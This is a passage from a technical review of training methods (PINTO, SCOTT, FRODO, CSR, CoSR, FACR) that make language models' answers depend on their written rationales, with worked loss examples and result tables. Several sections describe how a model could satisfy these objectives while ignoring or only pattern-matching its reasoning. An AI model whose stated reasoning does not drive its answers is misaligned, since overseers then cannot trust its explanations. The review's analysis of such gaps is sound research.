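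A model that ignores the rationale gives the same probabilities in both cases. On a yes/no question, its probabilities for Yw and Yl sum to 1, so its total loss is lowest when it puts 0.5 on each, which gives 1.39. More confidence raises the total, since a model that puts 0.95 on Yw has a loss of 0.05 on one example and 3.00 on the other. A model that follows the rationale can put 0.95 on the right target both times, for a total of 0.10. With five options and a wrong answer drawn at random, the lowest loss without reading the rationale rises to 2.77, because the model has to spread half of its probability over four wrong options.

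The loss requires the answer to vary with R but does not determine which part of R the model uses, which causes problems later. An earlier method damaged the rationale and trained the model to be less confident in its answer.

### Lower confidence when the rationale is damaged

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses one model to write rationales and another to answer. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, writes a separate rationale for each answer option, from a prompt that presents that option as correct. T5-base (220 million parameters) reads the question, the options and one option's rationale, and scores that option by the average log-probability of the option's tokens. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the options, and only T5 is trained.

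GPT-NeoX writes a separate rationale for each answer option because a single rationale often gives away an answer, which T5 could simply copy. With one for each option, T5 has to compare the rationales and pick the better one. For a question about where to put leftover cake, GPT-NeoX wrote that a refrigerator stores food and that an oven bakes cakes. T5 chose the oven after ordinary training and the refrigerator after PINTO's training.

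PINTO adds a second loss on damaged rationales. In each batch the developers pick one of two kinds of damage at random. They either mask the rationale, so that T5 cannot attend to it, or replace 30% of its tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. T5 then trains towards a softened target:

Q′ = (1 − ε) · Q + ε · U

Q puts all the probability on the correct option, U spreads it evenly across the options, and ε is a setting between 0 and 1. With five options and ε = 0.2, the correct option gets 0.84 and each of the others gets 0.04. The correct option is still the most likely, so T5 learns to be less certain without a sound rationale, but not to change its answer.

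This only slightly penalizes a model that ignores its rationale. In the example with ε = 0.2, such a model could assign the correct option a probability of 0.92 whether or not the rationale was intact, and its combined loss would be only 0.12 above the best attainable. On a pair with opposite answers, ignoring the rationale raises the combined loss by at least 1.39.

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by the simulatability score LAS. They used StrategyQA and three multiple-choice sets, with five options in CommonsenseQA, four in OpenBookQA and eight in QASC. The scores are in points:

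| Training of T5-base | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rationales | 18.75 | 1.50 | 17.03 | 37.91 |
| Question dropped at random | 20.40 | 0.62 | 18.76 | 37.54 |
| Masking only | 17.44 | 1.74 | 13.06 | 34.06 |
| Token replacement only | 22.54 | 2.11 | 18.01 | 34.61 |
| PINTO (both) | 24.22 | 3.35 | 18.02 | 38.98 |

PINTO beat ordinary training on all four datasets, but by only about one point on OpenBookQA and QASC. Masking alone lowered the score on three of the four. Randomly dropping the question, an older technique that makes the model rely on the rationale, did slightly better than PINTO on OpenBookQA. When the researchers replaced T5-base with RoBERTa-Large, a stronger answering model, PINTO lost its gain on CommonsenseQA, scoring 29.36 against 29.50 for ordinary training.

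A stress test is more informative than LAS. The researchers gave GPT-NeoX a randomly chosen different question with the original answer options, and passed the resulting rationales to the answering model. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.88 and 0.35 for ordinary training. PINTO's model was therefore about three or four times as sensitive to the change. Some of the mismatched rationales may have remained useful because the answer options were the same, but the drops were small enough that most of the model's correct answers evidently did not need the right rationale.

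### Making the wrong answer the target

In PINTO, GPT-NeoX already wrote rationales for wrong options. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) turns such rationales into training examples with the wrong option as the target. SCOTT is a distillation method, in which a small student model learns from the output of a larger teacher. The teacher is again GPT-NeoX, and the student is T5-3B, which writes the rationale and the answer itself.

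The student's ordinary loss covers the rationale and the correct answer. For the counterfactual loss, the researchers pick a wrong answer, have the teacher justify it as though it were right, and place that text in the student's output. The student then trains to continue with the wrong answer:

L_counterfactual = −log P(Yl | X, Rl)

The loss applies to the answer tokens only. If it also covered the rationale, the student would learn to write arguments for wrong answers.

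A teacher that writes bad rationales undermines this scheme. In 100 rationales by GPT-3 on StrategyQA, the researchers found that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. They therefore changed how the teacher chooses words. At each step it computes the probability of a candidate token t given the intended answer, and again given a wrong answer or none, and picks the token with the highest value of

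log P(t | X, Yw) + log [P(t | X, Yw) / P(t | X, Yl)]

If one token has probability 0.30 whichever answer the teacher is asked to justify, and another has 0.15 under the intended answer and 0.03 under the wrong one, the first scores −1.20 and the second −0.29. The teacher therefore picks the second, even though the first has the higher probability. For a question about whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, ordinary decoding produced the remark that the back is not a fruit. Contrastive decoding produced the explanation that the spine supports the body and that a person with back pain could not pick strawberries.

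Three annotators judged 100 rationales per decoding method. The rationale supported the answer in 48% of cases with ordinary decoding and in 63% with contrastive decoding against a wrong answer. Even with contrastive decoding, more than a third of the rationales did not support the answer, and these rationales were for correct answers. Rationales for wrong answers are probably worse, since a model has fewer true facts to draw on.

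SCOTT also adds a keyword, [Factual] or [Counterfactual], at the start of the student's input and output to show which task it faces. On a yes/no question, the keyword lets the student ignore the rationale. It can learn to give its own answer after [Factual] and the opposite after [Counterfactual], which fits both examples. Bad rationales make this shortcut more attractive. If 37% of the counterfactual rationales supported neither answer, a student that relied on them could do no better than a probability of 0.5 on the target answer in those cases, and its average counterfactual loss would be about 0.29 even with a probability of 0.95 in all the others. A student using the keyword could keep that loss at 0.05. With five options, the keyword rules out the correct answer but leaves four wrong ones, so the student still has to read the rationale. In either case, training gives the student a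 reason to read only after [Counterfactual], because every rationale after [Factual] agrees with the question, as in ordinary training.

The results suggest that reading the rationale carried over anyway. In Wang and colleagues' charts, students trained with the counterfactual loss had higher LAS scores than students trained without it on all four datasets, at comparable accuracy. They also replaced half the tokens of the student's own rationale at random and measured the drop in accuracy. A student trained on rationales written by people lost as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so it was largely ignoring its rationales. Students of the contrastive teacher lost more, and the counterfactual loss increased the drop further, even on CREAK, a true/false dataset where the keyword shortcut would have worked. The training never included random tokens, so this test differs from what the student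 practised, but a model can fail on garbled text for reasons unrelated to the text's logic.

The researchers also gave the students better rationales, which the teacher had written after seeing the correct answer, and accuracy rose most for the students with counterfactual training. A user who corrects such a model's rationale is therefore more likely to correct its answer. Some of the accuracy gain may come from students copying the answer from the rationale, since a rationale written to defend the correct option tends to name it. Larger students were more accurate but had lower LAS scores, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their ability to answer without the rationale. The counterfactual loss raised LAS scores at every model size tested.

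### FRODO's two models

Like PINTO, Paul and colleagues' FRODO uses one model to write the rationale and another to answer, but it trains both. Its rationale model has to produce a single line of argument, whereas PINTO's wrote a rationale for every answer option.

Large models wrote the training text. GPT-3 generated the correct rationales in an earlier project by other researchers. To get incorrect ones, Paul and colleagues gave a large model a question, its correct answer and two worked examples, and asked for counterfactual steps. They sampled two counterfactual rationales per training question. They also collected irrelevant rationales, which contain facts that don't bear on the question. There are equal numbers of correct, counterfactual and irrelevant rationales, from 5,492 of each for StrategyQA to 20,138 of each for OpenBookQA.

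The writing model first gets supervised fine-tuning on the correct rationales, then DPO, with a correct rationale as the preferred output and a counterfactual or irrelevant one as the dispreferred output.

The answering model is separate. It receives the question and a rationale and trains on a weighted sum of three losses:

L_answer = −log P(Yw | X, Rw)

L_counter = −log P(Yl | X, Rl)

L_margin = max(0, m − IE), where IE = log P(Yw | X, Rw) − log P(Yw | X, Rl)

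The answer loss is ordinary supervised training, and the counterfactual loss is SCOTT's without the keyword. The margin loss uses a single-question version of the indirect effect. It compares how likely the correct answer is after the correct rationale and after the counterfactual one, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least m, which Paul and colleagues set to 1. They print this loss with a different sign, which matters when reimplementing the method.

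At test time, the writing model generates one rationale and the answering model takes it as input. The answering model was trained on GPT-3's rationales, but the writing model is much smaller than GPT-3. In the main experiments it is T5-large, T5-3B, LLaMA-2-7B or Mistral-7B.

### One question through the three losses

FRODO's published overview again uses the question of whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan. In the correct rationale, Vulcan is the god of fire, so Yw is "no", while in the counterfactual rationale he is a god of the sea, so Yl is "yes". The numbers from here on are invented.

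In a worked example for the model that writes rationales, the reference model gives the correct rationale a log-probability of −40 and the counterfactual one −42. Partway through DPO training, the model gives them −38 and −46. Each rationale's score is the change in its log-probability times β, the scaling constant in DPO, which FRODO sets to 0.25. The scores are therefore 0.25 · 2 = 0.5 and 0.25 · (−4) = −1.0. Their difference is 1.5, so the loss is −log σ(1.5) ≈ 0.20, down from 0.69 at the start of training.

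The answering model begins with a strong opinion of its own. It says "no" with probability 0.90 after the correct rationale and still with 0.70 after the counterfactual one. Training should bring it to something like the right-hand column:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "no" after Rw | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "no" after Rl | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Answer loss | 0.11 | 0.05 |
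| Counterfactual loss | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| IE | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Margin loss, m − IE | 0.75 | 0 |
| Margin loss as printed, m + IE | 1.25 | 3.25 |

The answer loss is already small at the start, so ordinary training would barely change this model. The counterfactual loss causes most of the change. The margin loss adds to it until "no" is 2.7 times as likely after the correct rationale as after the counterfactual one, at which point the margin loss is zero. On a yes/no question the two losses largely overlap, since making "no" less likely makes "yes" more likely. With eight options they differ, because the counterfactual loss trains the model to switch to a specific answer, while the margin loss only requires it to become less sure of the old one.

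The last row follows the formula in the paper, max(0, t · IE + m), with t = 1 and m = 1. It grows as the model becomes more dependent on the rationale. The equally weighted sum of the three losses would rise from 2.56 to 3.41 between the two columns, so training would work against the change it is meant to produce. The printed loss reaches zero only when IE is −1 or lower, which means that "no" is at least 2.7 times as likely after the model reads that Vulcan rules the sea as after it reads that he rules fire.

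The usual margin ranking loss is max(0, −t · (s1 − s2) + m), where s1 and s2 are two scores and t = 1 means that s1 should be higher. The printed formula is probably missing the minus sign before t. As printed, the loss would punish dependence, but Paul and colleagues say it is meant to widen the margin between the correct and the counterfactual case. Removing the loss from their training also lowered the indirect effect, while removing a loss that punished dependence should have raised it.

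The papers also compute IE differently. One version uses log-probabilities, as here, while the published one uses logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model could therefore reduce the logit version of the loss without changing its answers, by raising all its logits equally whenever the rationale looks correct. This would not reduce the log-probability version.

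### What the tests of FRODO found

The main test of dependence is the CIE, here in its accuracy version, with rationales by GPT-4. Paul and colleagues report the following for T5-3B on StrategyQA and on QuaRel, a set of two-option questions about how one quantity affects another:

| Training | StrategyQA CIE | QuaRel CIE |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| SFT with rationales | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
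| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the margin loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

FRODO gained 7.7 points on StrategyQA and 2.0 on QuaRel over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on rationales. The counterfactual loss contributed more than the margin loss on both datasets, and without it FRODO scored below SFT on QuaRel. The QuaRel differences could be due to chance, since an indirect effect near 30 measured on 500 test questions has a standard error of 2 to 2.5 points.

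Accuracy complicates even the StrategyQA result, because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose. In the same paper, T5-3B gets 82.1% of StrategyQA questions right with FRODO and 65.1% with SFT on rationales. Dividing each CIE by the accuracy gives 0.49 for both. On QuaRel the ratios are 0.33 for FRODO and 0.35 for SFT with rationales. These ratios are rough, since the accuracy figures come from rationales that the small models wrote and the CIE from GPT-4's, but they give no sign that FRODO's right answers were more likely than the baseline's to change with the rationale. The larger effect may come entirely from FRODO having more right answers. Reporting the share of changed answers separately for questions that both models get right would test this.

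The test also does not evaluate the writing model, because GPT-4 supplies the rationales. Evidence on DPO comes from a manual check of 100 rationales from each version of the writing model. After SFT alone, 74% were relevant on QuaRel and 54% on OpenBookQA. After DPO, 77% and 59% were relevant, a difference of three and five rationales. Of the errors that remained after DPO, 40% were invalid steps that led to wrong answers, and 56% were steps with too little information to support a correct answer.

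FRODO's LAS score on StrategyQA, again with T5-3B, is well above those of SCOTT, SFT with rationales, and prompting alone. Paul and colleagues attribute this to DPO. But LAS depends on both the model that writes the rationale and the model that answers. More explicit rationales and an answering model that follows them more closely would each make the answers easier to predict, and these scores do not separate the two effects.

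In one of their examples, the question is whether the Illuminati card game is still popular, and the expected answer is "no". After SFT, the writer produced only that the game came out in the 1980s, and the final answer was "yes". After DPO, it added that the game was discontinued in the 1990s, and the final answer became "no". The dataset's own rationale mentions a new edition in 2007, so the added fact is at best misleading. The answer plausibly followed the rationale, and it was correct because the invented fact happened to support "no".

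### Copied answers and poor rationales

A model can fit the counterfactual pair perfectly by using only the sentence that states the answer. For example, GPT-3's rationale for a QuaRel question about soapbox cars concludes that the cars that weighed less moved faster, and "weighed less" is one of the two options. A counterfactual rationale would presumably end with "weighed more". The model can bring both losses close to zero by matching the conclusion to an option, whatever argument precedes it. FRODO's counterfactual loss and margin loss therefore cannot discourage the copying that Paul and colleagues saw in their SFT baseline. CIE would not reveal the copying either if the test's rationales also state the answer.

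PINTO avoids much of this problem by giving the model a rationale for every option, so copying a rationale's conclusion doesn't help it choose. This requires writing or generating all those rationales, and the model may still not judge between them if it can answer from the question alone. If a method must use a single rationale, a developer can delete, before training, any sentence that states the answer. The model then has to work out the answer from the remaining steps, provided they imply it.

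The rationales used for training often don't support the labelled answer. Paul and colleagues give a GPT-3 rationale for a QASC question about which water formation clouds produce. The labelled answer is "beads", but the rationale explains how rain forms, and "rain" is another of the options. Training on this example teaches the model to disregard what the rationale argues for, which is the opposite of the aim. SCOTT's teacher, with ordinary decoding, similarly wrote that the writer Sam Harris is a Hindu and that Shiva is a Hindu god, then concluded that he does not worship Shiva. A model can get that example right only by reading the conclusion or by ignoring the rationale.

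Counterfactual rationales can also be hard to label. SCOTT's teacher is given the wrong answer to defend, so the target is at least explicit. FRODO's prompt asks for counterfactual steps but names only the correct answer. With two options, the target has to be the other one. With eight, the steps may support several options or none, and someone has to decide which option is Yl. Even with two options, a rationale can fail to support its target. Training on the conditional rationale about the albatross would teach the model to answer "no" based on a condition that does not hold.

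How much the writer matters is clearest from the PINTO experiments, in which Wang and colleagues varied the model that wrote the rationales while T5-base did the answering. On CommonsenseQA the LAS scores were:

| Rationale writer | Ordinary training | PINTO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 13.64 | 14.63 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 15.81 | 16.09 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 18.75 | 24.22 |
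| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 22.99 | 23.54 |

Under ordinary training, using GPT-3 instead of GPT-2 to write the rationales raised faithfulness by more than nine points. PINTO's extra loss raised it by about one point or less with three of the four rationale-writing models, and by 5.5 points with GPT-NeoX, the one used in the main experiments. A claim that an objective raised faithfulness therefore needs a baseline trained on rationales from the same model, and preferably results with more than one rationale-writing model.

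Paul and colleagues kept only the training questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly, because its accuracy on StrategyQA was low and they suspected its rationales there. This removes some bad examples, but a model can reach a correct answer with a bad rationale. For example, GPT-3 argued that nobody can build a house on an asteroid because of the extreme gravitational pull. Asteroids have very weak gravity, but the example would pass the filter because the answer "no" is correct. The filter also removes the questions that the larger model found hard, where a small model would gain most from reading a rationale. A stricter check would delete the stated answer from each rationale, correct or counterfactual, and have a separate model infer the answer from the remaining text. If that model cannot recover the label, the pair should not go into the training set.

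## Penalizing or rewarding according to whether the answer changes

Training on counterfactual rationales requires a target answer for each one, but another family of objectives does not. The developer damages the rationale, runs the model again, and adjusts the weights according to whether the answer changed. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) developed one such objective, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*. The latest version of the paper, from January 2026, is titled *Causal Consistency Regularization*, but the figures below come from the earlier version. In that version, the researchers print only short fragments of the code and say they will release it once the paper is accepted. Until then, anyone who wants to use CSR has to build it from the description.

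### One training step of CSR

CSR fine-tunes a model on questions with known answers. A single step runs as follows:

1. The model reads the question X and writes a rationale R and an answer. The task loss is −log P(Y | X, R), where Y is the correct answer.
2. A small editor model changes one to three operators in R, for example a minus to a plus, which gives the altered rationale R′.
3. A verifier checks both texts. If it accepts R and rejects R′, the step continues. Otherwise only the task loss counts.
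4. The model reads X with R′ in a second forward pass and produces a second distribution over answers.
5. The weights move to reduce the total loss

L = −log P(Y | X, R) − λ · D(p(Y | X, R) ‖ p(Y | X, R′))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ is 0.5 in the main experiments. Because the loss subtracts D, training pushes the two distributions apart.

What counts as an operator depends on the task. In arithmetic it is a plus, minus, times or division sign. In ProofWriter, a set of deduction problems, the editor can invert a rule or drop a premise. In HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, it can replace the name that links the documents. The verifier also varies by task, and for Python programming problems an edit counts only if it makes at least one supplied unit test fail. Because the verifier must accept R, CSR also excludes questions on which the model's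 own reasoning is faulty, and so trains dependence only on sound rationales.

The two distributions need a defined set of answers. For PubMedQA's biomedical questions, these are the tokens for yes, no and maybe. For GSM8K, Akter and colleagues use number tokens. Llama-2, their main model, writes numbers one digit at a time, so a distribution over only the first token could reflect a change from 12 to 28 but not from 12 to 18. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to handle multi-digit numbers explicitly.

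The editor is a six-layer transformer that trains alongside this process by REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes sampled actions more likely in proportion to their reward. Its reward is

reward = validity + 0.1 · D − 0.05 · length

Validity is 1 if the verifier accepts R and rejects R′, and 0 otherwise. Length is the size of the edit. An edit of length 1 that breaks the logic but leaves the answer distribution unchanged gets a reward of 0.95. If it also shifts the distribution from 0.9/0.1 to 0.1/0.9, the reward is 1.13. The same shift from an edit that doesn't break the logic gets 0.13. The editor should therefore learn to prioritize breaking the logic, then to choose the break that changes the answer distribution most. One of the printed code fragments omits the validity term, which would reward the editor for changing the answer distribution whether or not the edit breaks the logic.

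CSR rewards its editor more for broken steps to which the model already responds, whereas an adversary would look for broken steps that the model overlooks. On mathematics problems, 72% of the editor's edits fall in the last 30% of the reasoning steps. The implementation behind the main results, which takes less compute, also applies the loss only to the last 30% of the operators. Both concentrate the training on the end of the rationale, so a model could satisfy much of the objective by using only the last line or two.

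### What the divergence rewards

Take a yes/no question on which the model, after reading its own rationale, gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the altered rationale leaves it undecided, the divergence is

0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The table gives this and three other cases. The two right-hand columns show how strongly each objective lowers the logit of the old answer after R′, first for CSR's divergence (before multiplication by λ) and then for the counterfactual loss of SCOTT and FRODO, which names the other answer as the target.

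| Answer probabilities after R′ | Divergence (nats) | CSR loss, λ = 0.5 | Push from the divergence | Push from the counterfactual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.37 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1.76 | −0.77 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.01, 0.99 | 3.82 | −1.80 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The divergence has no upper bound. Lowering the old answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.07 nats to it and cuts the loss by 1.04, although the model had already switched its answer. On a different question, lowering the correct answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the task loss by only 0.81. Training could therefore reduce the total loss by losing a right answer on one question while producing a more extreme reaction on another. Akter and colleagues smooth probabilities close to zero, which bounds the divergence, but the bound depends on the amount of smoothing.

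Bounded distance measures avoid the problem and seem to only slightly reduce the share of correct answers that change after a logical edit (COS). The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the divergence in CSR but symmetric, cannot exceed 0.69 nats, and the total variation distance cannot exceed 1. On GSM8K, COS was 85.1% with CSR's usual divergence, 83.7% with Jensen–Shannon and 82.4% with total variation. These gaps are about as large as the spread between random seeds. Akter and colleagues kept the unbounded version because it trained most stably. They also tried training towards a uniform distribution after R′, much as PINTO softens its targets, and found that this lowered accuracy more.

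λ matters more than the choice of distance. COS on GSM8K rose from 45.2 at λ = 0.1 to 78.3 at 0.3 and 85.8 at 0.6, then fell to 78.9 at 1.0, so putting more weight on pushing answers apart eventually led to fewer answers changing. At λ = 1.5 the training loss varied almost three times as much as in standard fine-tuning, as one might expect from a term that can keep growing.

The right-hand columns of the table show a less obvious weakness of the divergence. When a model ignores its rationale, it gives the same distribution after R and R′, so both the divergence and its gradient are zero and training has no effect. The gradient is largest when the model has already switched its answer. The counterfactual loss, by contrast, has its largest gradient when the model ignores the rationale. The divergence's zero gradient probably explains why CSR's editor needs a reward for impact, since training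 can only begin from edits that already shift the answer a little. When Akter and colleagues removed that part of the reward, COS fell by 12.2 points on average.

The divergence also doesn't measure whether the new answer follows from the altered reasoning. In one example, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys 4 packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The rationale ends with "20 − 8 = 12", and the altered version changes this to "20 + 8 = 12". A model after standard fine-tuning still answers 12, while the CSR model answers 28. Akter and colleagues conclude that the standard model ignores the calculation, but a model that copied the last number from its rationale would also answer 12, because the altered text still gives 12 as the result. CSR's term would also have rewarded a change to 7 or 500 as much as the change to 28.

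A model could even satisfy CSR while working out every answer from the question. It would only need to give its own answer when the rationale is sound and a different one when the rationale contains a false equation, such as 20 + 8 = 12. Such a model would also score well on COS, which likewise breaks the logic and counts how often the answer changes. It would check the written steps for errors but not use them to calculate the answer.

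### The reported gains

The main experiments used Llama-2-13B. Standard fine-tuning is the baseline. Process supervision trains on rationales that people wrote or that a checker verified. A process reward model learns to score individual steps for correctness, and the language model then trains to raise those scores. The COS results, in percent, were:

| Data | Standard fine-tuning | Process supervision | Process reward model | CSR |
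|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 45.7 | 52.3 | 85.1 |
| HotpotQA | 25.1 | 43.2 | 49.8 | 84.6 |
| ProofWriter | 19.8 | 41.3 | 47.9 | 82.3 |
| PubMedQA | 28.7 | 42.1 | 41.4 | 67.3 |
| Natural Questions | 18.3 | – | – | 34.9 |

On the first four datasets, CSR gained at least 25 points over the process reward model, with accuracy within a point of standard fine-tuning. The comparison favors CSR, however, because its loss optimizes the quantity that COS measures, while the other methods train for correct steps. There is no reason to expect that rewarding correct steps would make a model abandon a right answer when a step is wrong.

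The gains shrink as it becomes less clear what counts as an operator. PubMedQA rationales are prose, so the researchers compiled a list of operators containing medical entities, 25 causal verbs such as "prevents", and 15 evidential phrases such as "supports". COS was 43.2 with the entities alone, 58.6 with the verbs added, and 67.3 with the full list. It was 58.9 when a classifier had to find the operators without supervision. For Natural Questions, a set of open factual questions, the model retrieved five passages and cited them in its rationale. The operators were markers such as "according to", connectives such as "because", and the citations. CSR roughly doubled COS, but about two thirds of the correct answers stayed the same after an edit. This is not necessarily a fault, since an answer that appears in three of the five passages should not change because of a wrong citation.

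Akter and colleagues also varied the editor to see whether a model could learn a trick instead of the logic. On GSM8K, random operator swaps gave a COS of 61.2, a fixed set of swaps 71.3, a more diverse set 82.1 and the learned editor 85.1. HotpotQA shows the same order, from 59.8 to 84.6. They rate the last three editors' resistance to "gaming" as low, medium or high, but base these ratings on the COS scores rather than a separate test. On GSM8K, the three-point difference between diverse swaps and the learned editor is within the noise, so a team short of time could start with diverse swaps and lose little, at least in arithmetic.

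Weak verifiers lower COS less than one might expect. The strongest GSM8K verifier had a precision of 94.2%, meaning that about 6% of the edits it judged to break the logic did not, and COS with it was 85.1. COS fell to 79.4 with a verifier of 78.6% precision and to 71.8 with one of 61.3%. On HotpotQA it fell from 84.6 to 69.3 over a similar range. Akter and colleagues call this graceful degradation, but it can also be read less favorably, because with the weakest verifier nearly four in ten accepted edits gave the model no reason to change its answer, and training pushed it to change anyway.

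The paraphrase score SIS, the share of correct answers that survive harmless rewording, helps show whether a model has started changing its answers indiscriminately. With CSR, it rose from 65.8 to 86.2 on PubMedQA and from 78.2 to 94.3 on HotpotQA, so the CSR models were steadier under paraphrase as well as more responsive to broken logic. This is good evidence against indiscriminate changes, though no term in the loss rewards stability and the researchers do not isolate what caused the gain. The comparison of verifiers covers COS and accuracy but not SIS, which would have been most useful there.

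The evidence for CSR comes from one group's experiments, and some of the numbers need independent replication. Akter and colleagues report gains of up to 70 points in the abstract, but the largest gain over standard fine-tuning in their results is 62.7. Standard fine-tuning has a HotpotQA COS of 25.1 in one table and 28.1 in another. An accuracy of 81.3% on GSM8K is also strikingly high for Llama-2-13B after ordinary fine-tuning. These problems don't show that CSR fails, and the group also reports gains on kinds of edit that were not used in training.

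### What the theorems assume

One of Akter and colleagues' two main theorems compares ways of measuring faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the shift in the answer distribution after deleting chosen tokens of the rationale, and sufficiency is the shift after keeping only those tokens. The theorem states that the shift from a logical edit is, on average, at least as large as either. It assumes that the edited tokens directly cause the answer, that no other token in the rationale depends on them, and that the edit makes the smallest sufficient part of the rationale inconsistent while leaving the rest unchanged. The researchers annotated 200 rationales per dataset and judged 85.2% of the operators in GSM8K and 71.4% in PubMedQA to be real causes of the answer.

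Even with perfect operators, the proof is incomplete because it uses the key inequality between editing and deleting a step without deriving it. For example, a model could give two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when the reasoning is intact, 0.5 and 0.5 when a step is wrong, and 0.1 and 0.9 when that step is missing. Editing the step then produces a divergence of 0.37 and deleting it produces 1.76, which is the reverse of what the theorem requires. The assumptions don't exclude such a model.

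The other theorem states that training with CSR makes a model rely far more on its rationale than on a shortcut, such as a keyword in the question. It assumes that the shortcut has no causal connection to the edits, that the edits cover more than half of the reasoning operators, and that λ exceeds some minimum, which the theorem leaves unspecified. According to the proof, the shortcut influences the answer equally before and after the edit, so the divergence term does not push training to change that influence. But an equal shift in both distributions can still change the divergence. Suppose the distributions are 0.9/0.1 and 0.5/0.5, and a slightly stronger shortcut adds 0.01 to the first answer in both. They become 0.91/0.09 and 0.51/0.49, and the divergence rises from 0.368 to 0.374, so training would strengthen the shortcut a little. Akter and colleagues describe the theory as a set of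 guiding principles, not a guarantee in practice.

### Rewarding a change when a step is missing

Where CSR edits a step, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one. Their proposal grew out of a measure they call SLRC:

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that recover the answer on their own. If removing two of six steps changes the answer, and one of the six suffices alone, SLRC is 0.33 × (1 − 0.17), or 0.28. Computing it requires only the ability to send prompts to a model, so Basu and Chakraborty could apply it to sixteen models, many of them proprietary. On GSM8K, necessity was 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 8.8% for GPT-5.4. They credit reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks for the high scores, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues'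 finding that adding reinforcement learning lowered the pass rate on RFEval. Because Grok-4's developer has not disclosed its training, Basu and Chakraborty relied on the model's behavior to classify its reasoning mode as not trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

During reinforcement learning, Contrastive Step Reinforcement (CoSR) drops a random step from the model's rationale and asks for the answer again, to test whether the step was necessary. It rewards the model if the answer changes and penalizes it if not. The method doesn't need an editor or verifier, and it adds only two forward passes per example, one with a step missing and one with the steps shuffled. Because the reward applies to the whole output, it can also change how the model writes. For example, a model could learn not to repeat an earlier result, so that every step becomes necessary.

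It could equally learn to be worse at filling gaps. If the step 4 × 2 = 8 disappears from Jessie's rationale, the next step still contains the 8, and CoSR would penalize the model for answering 12. One of the sixteen models shows the wider problem. Kimi-K2.5 answered 96% of GSM8K problems correctly with a rationale and 2% without, yet only 1.4% of its individual steps were necessary. Its answers seem to depend on having a rationale but on no single line of it, and CoSR would treat it as a model that ignores its reasoning. (The 2% may partly reflect a failure to give usable answers, as the same model scored 3% without a rationale on a two-way sentiment task, where guessing gives 50%.)

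The training experiment is tiny. Basu and Chakraborty trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 200 GSM8K problems for one epoch, and they describe the results as preliminary. They compared CoSR with GRPO rewarded for correct answers only, CSR, and FARL, which combines reinforcement learning with unlearning of memorized answers. A fifth variant, LC-CoSR, adds a constraint meant to stop training from eroding faithfulness. The average rewards were:

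| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.343 |
| CSR with step removal | −0.343 |
| FARL | −0.331 |
| CoSR | −0.141 |
| LC-CoSR | −0.129 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that CSR gives no benefit over GRPO when the alteration is a missing step instead of a changed operator, and that CoSR does better, with 2.4 to 2.7 times the average reward of the other methods. The ratio means little because it depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward would reduce 2.7 to 1.3. The comparison is also doubtful. They describe the average reward as a measure of task performance, so it would not measure faithfulness, and if CoSR's figure includes its bonus for changed answers, the methods are on different scales. They acknowledge that SLRC still has to be measured after training.

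The same experiment suggests that dependence stayed low. LC-CoSR constrains the average divergence between the answer distributions with and without the dropped step, which Basu and Chakraborty use as a stand-in for necessity. This divergence was about 0.0000035 throughout the 50 training steps. For a model that puts 0.9 on its answer, that corresponds to a shift of less than 0.001 in that probability. Dropping a step therefore hardly affected the answer, even in the run with the highest reward. The constraint required the divergence to stay above −0.05, which no run could violate because a divergence cannot be negative. The absence of violations, which the researchers present as a sign that CoSR preserves reasoning, was therefore guaranteed.

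The same figure may explain why CSR and GRPO tied. A divergence this close to zero is nearly flat, so subtracting it from the loss would have barely changed training. If so, removing a single step was too weak an intervention for this model and task, and the tie is little evidence of how CSR performs with its own editor.

### Requiring no change when the edit is irrelevant

CSR and CoSR reward changes in the answer but do not train for stability. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains for both. Its system, FACR, recognizes pain and emotion in photographs of faces. It first estimates which action units (the small muscle movements into which psychologists divide facial expressions) are present, and stores each estimate as a number between 0 and 1. A classifier then predicts the emotion from those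 numbers. A causal graph lists which action units should matter for each class, and whether each one counts for or against it.

In training, the system sets one action unit at a time to zero and records the change Δ in the score of a class, meaning the score before minus the score after. Two terms then apply:

sensitivity loss = max(0, γ − s · Δ), for units that matter to the class

invariance loss = Δ², for all other units

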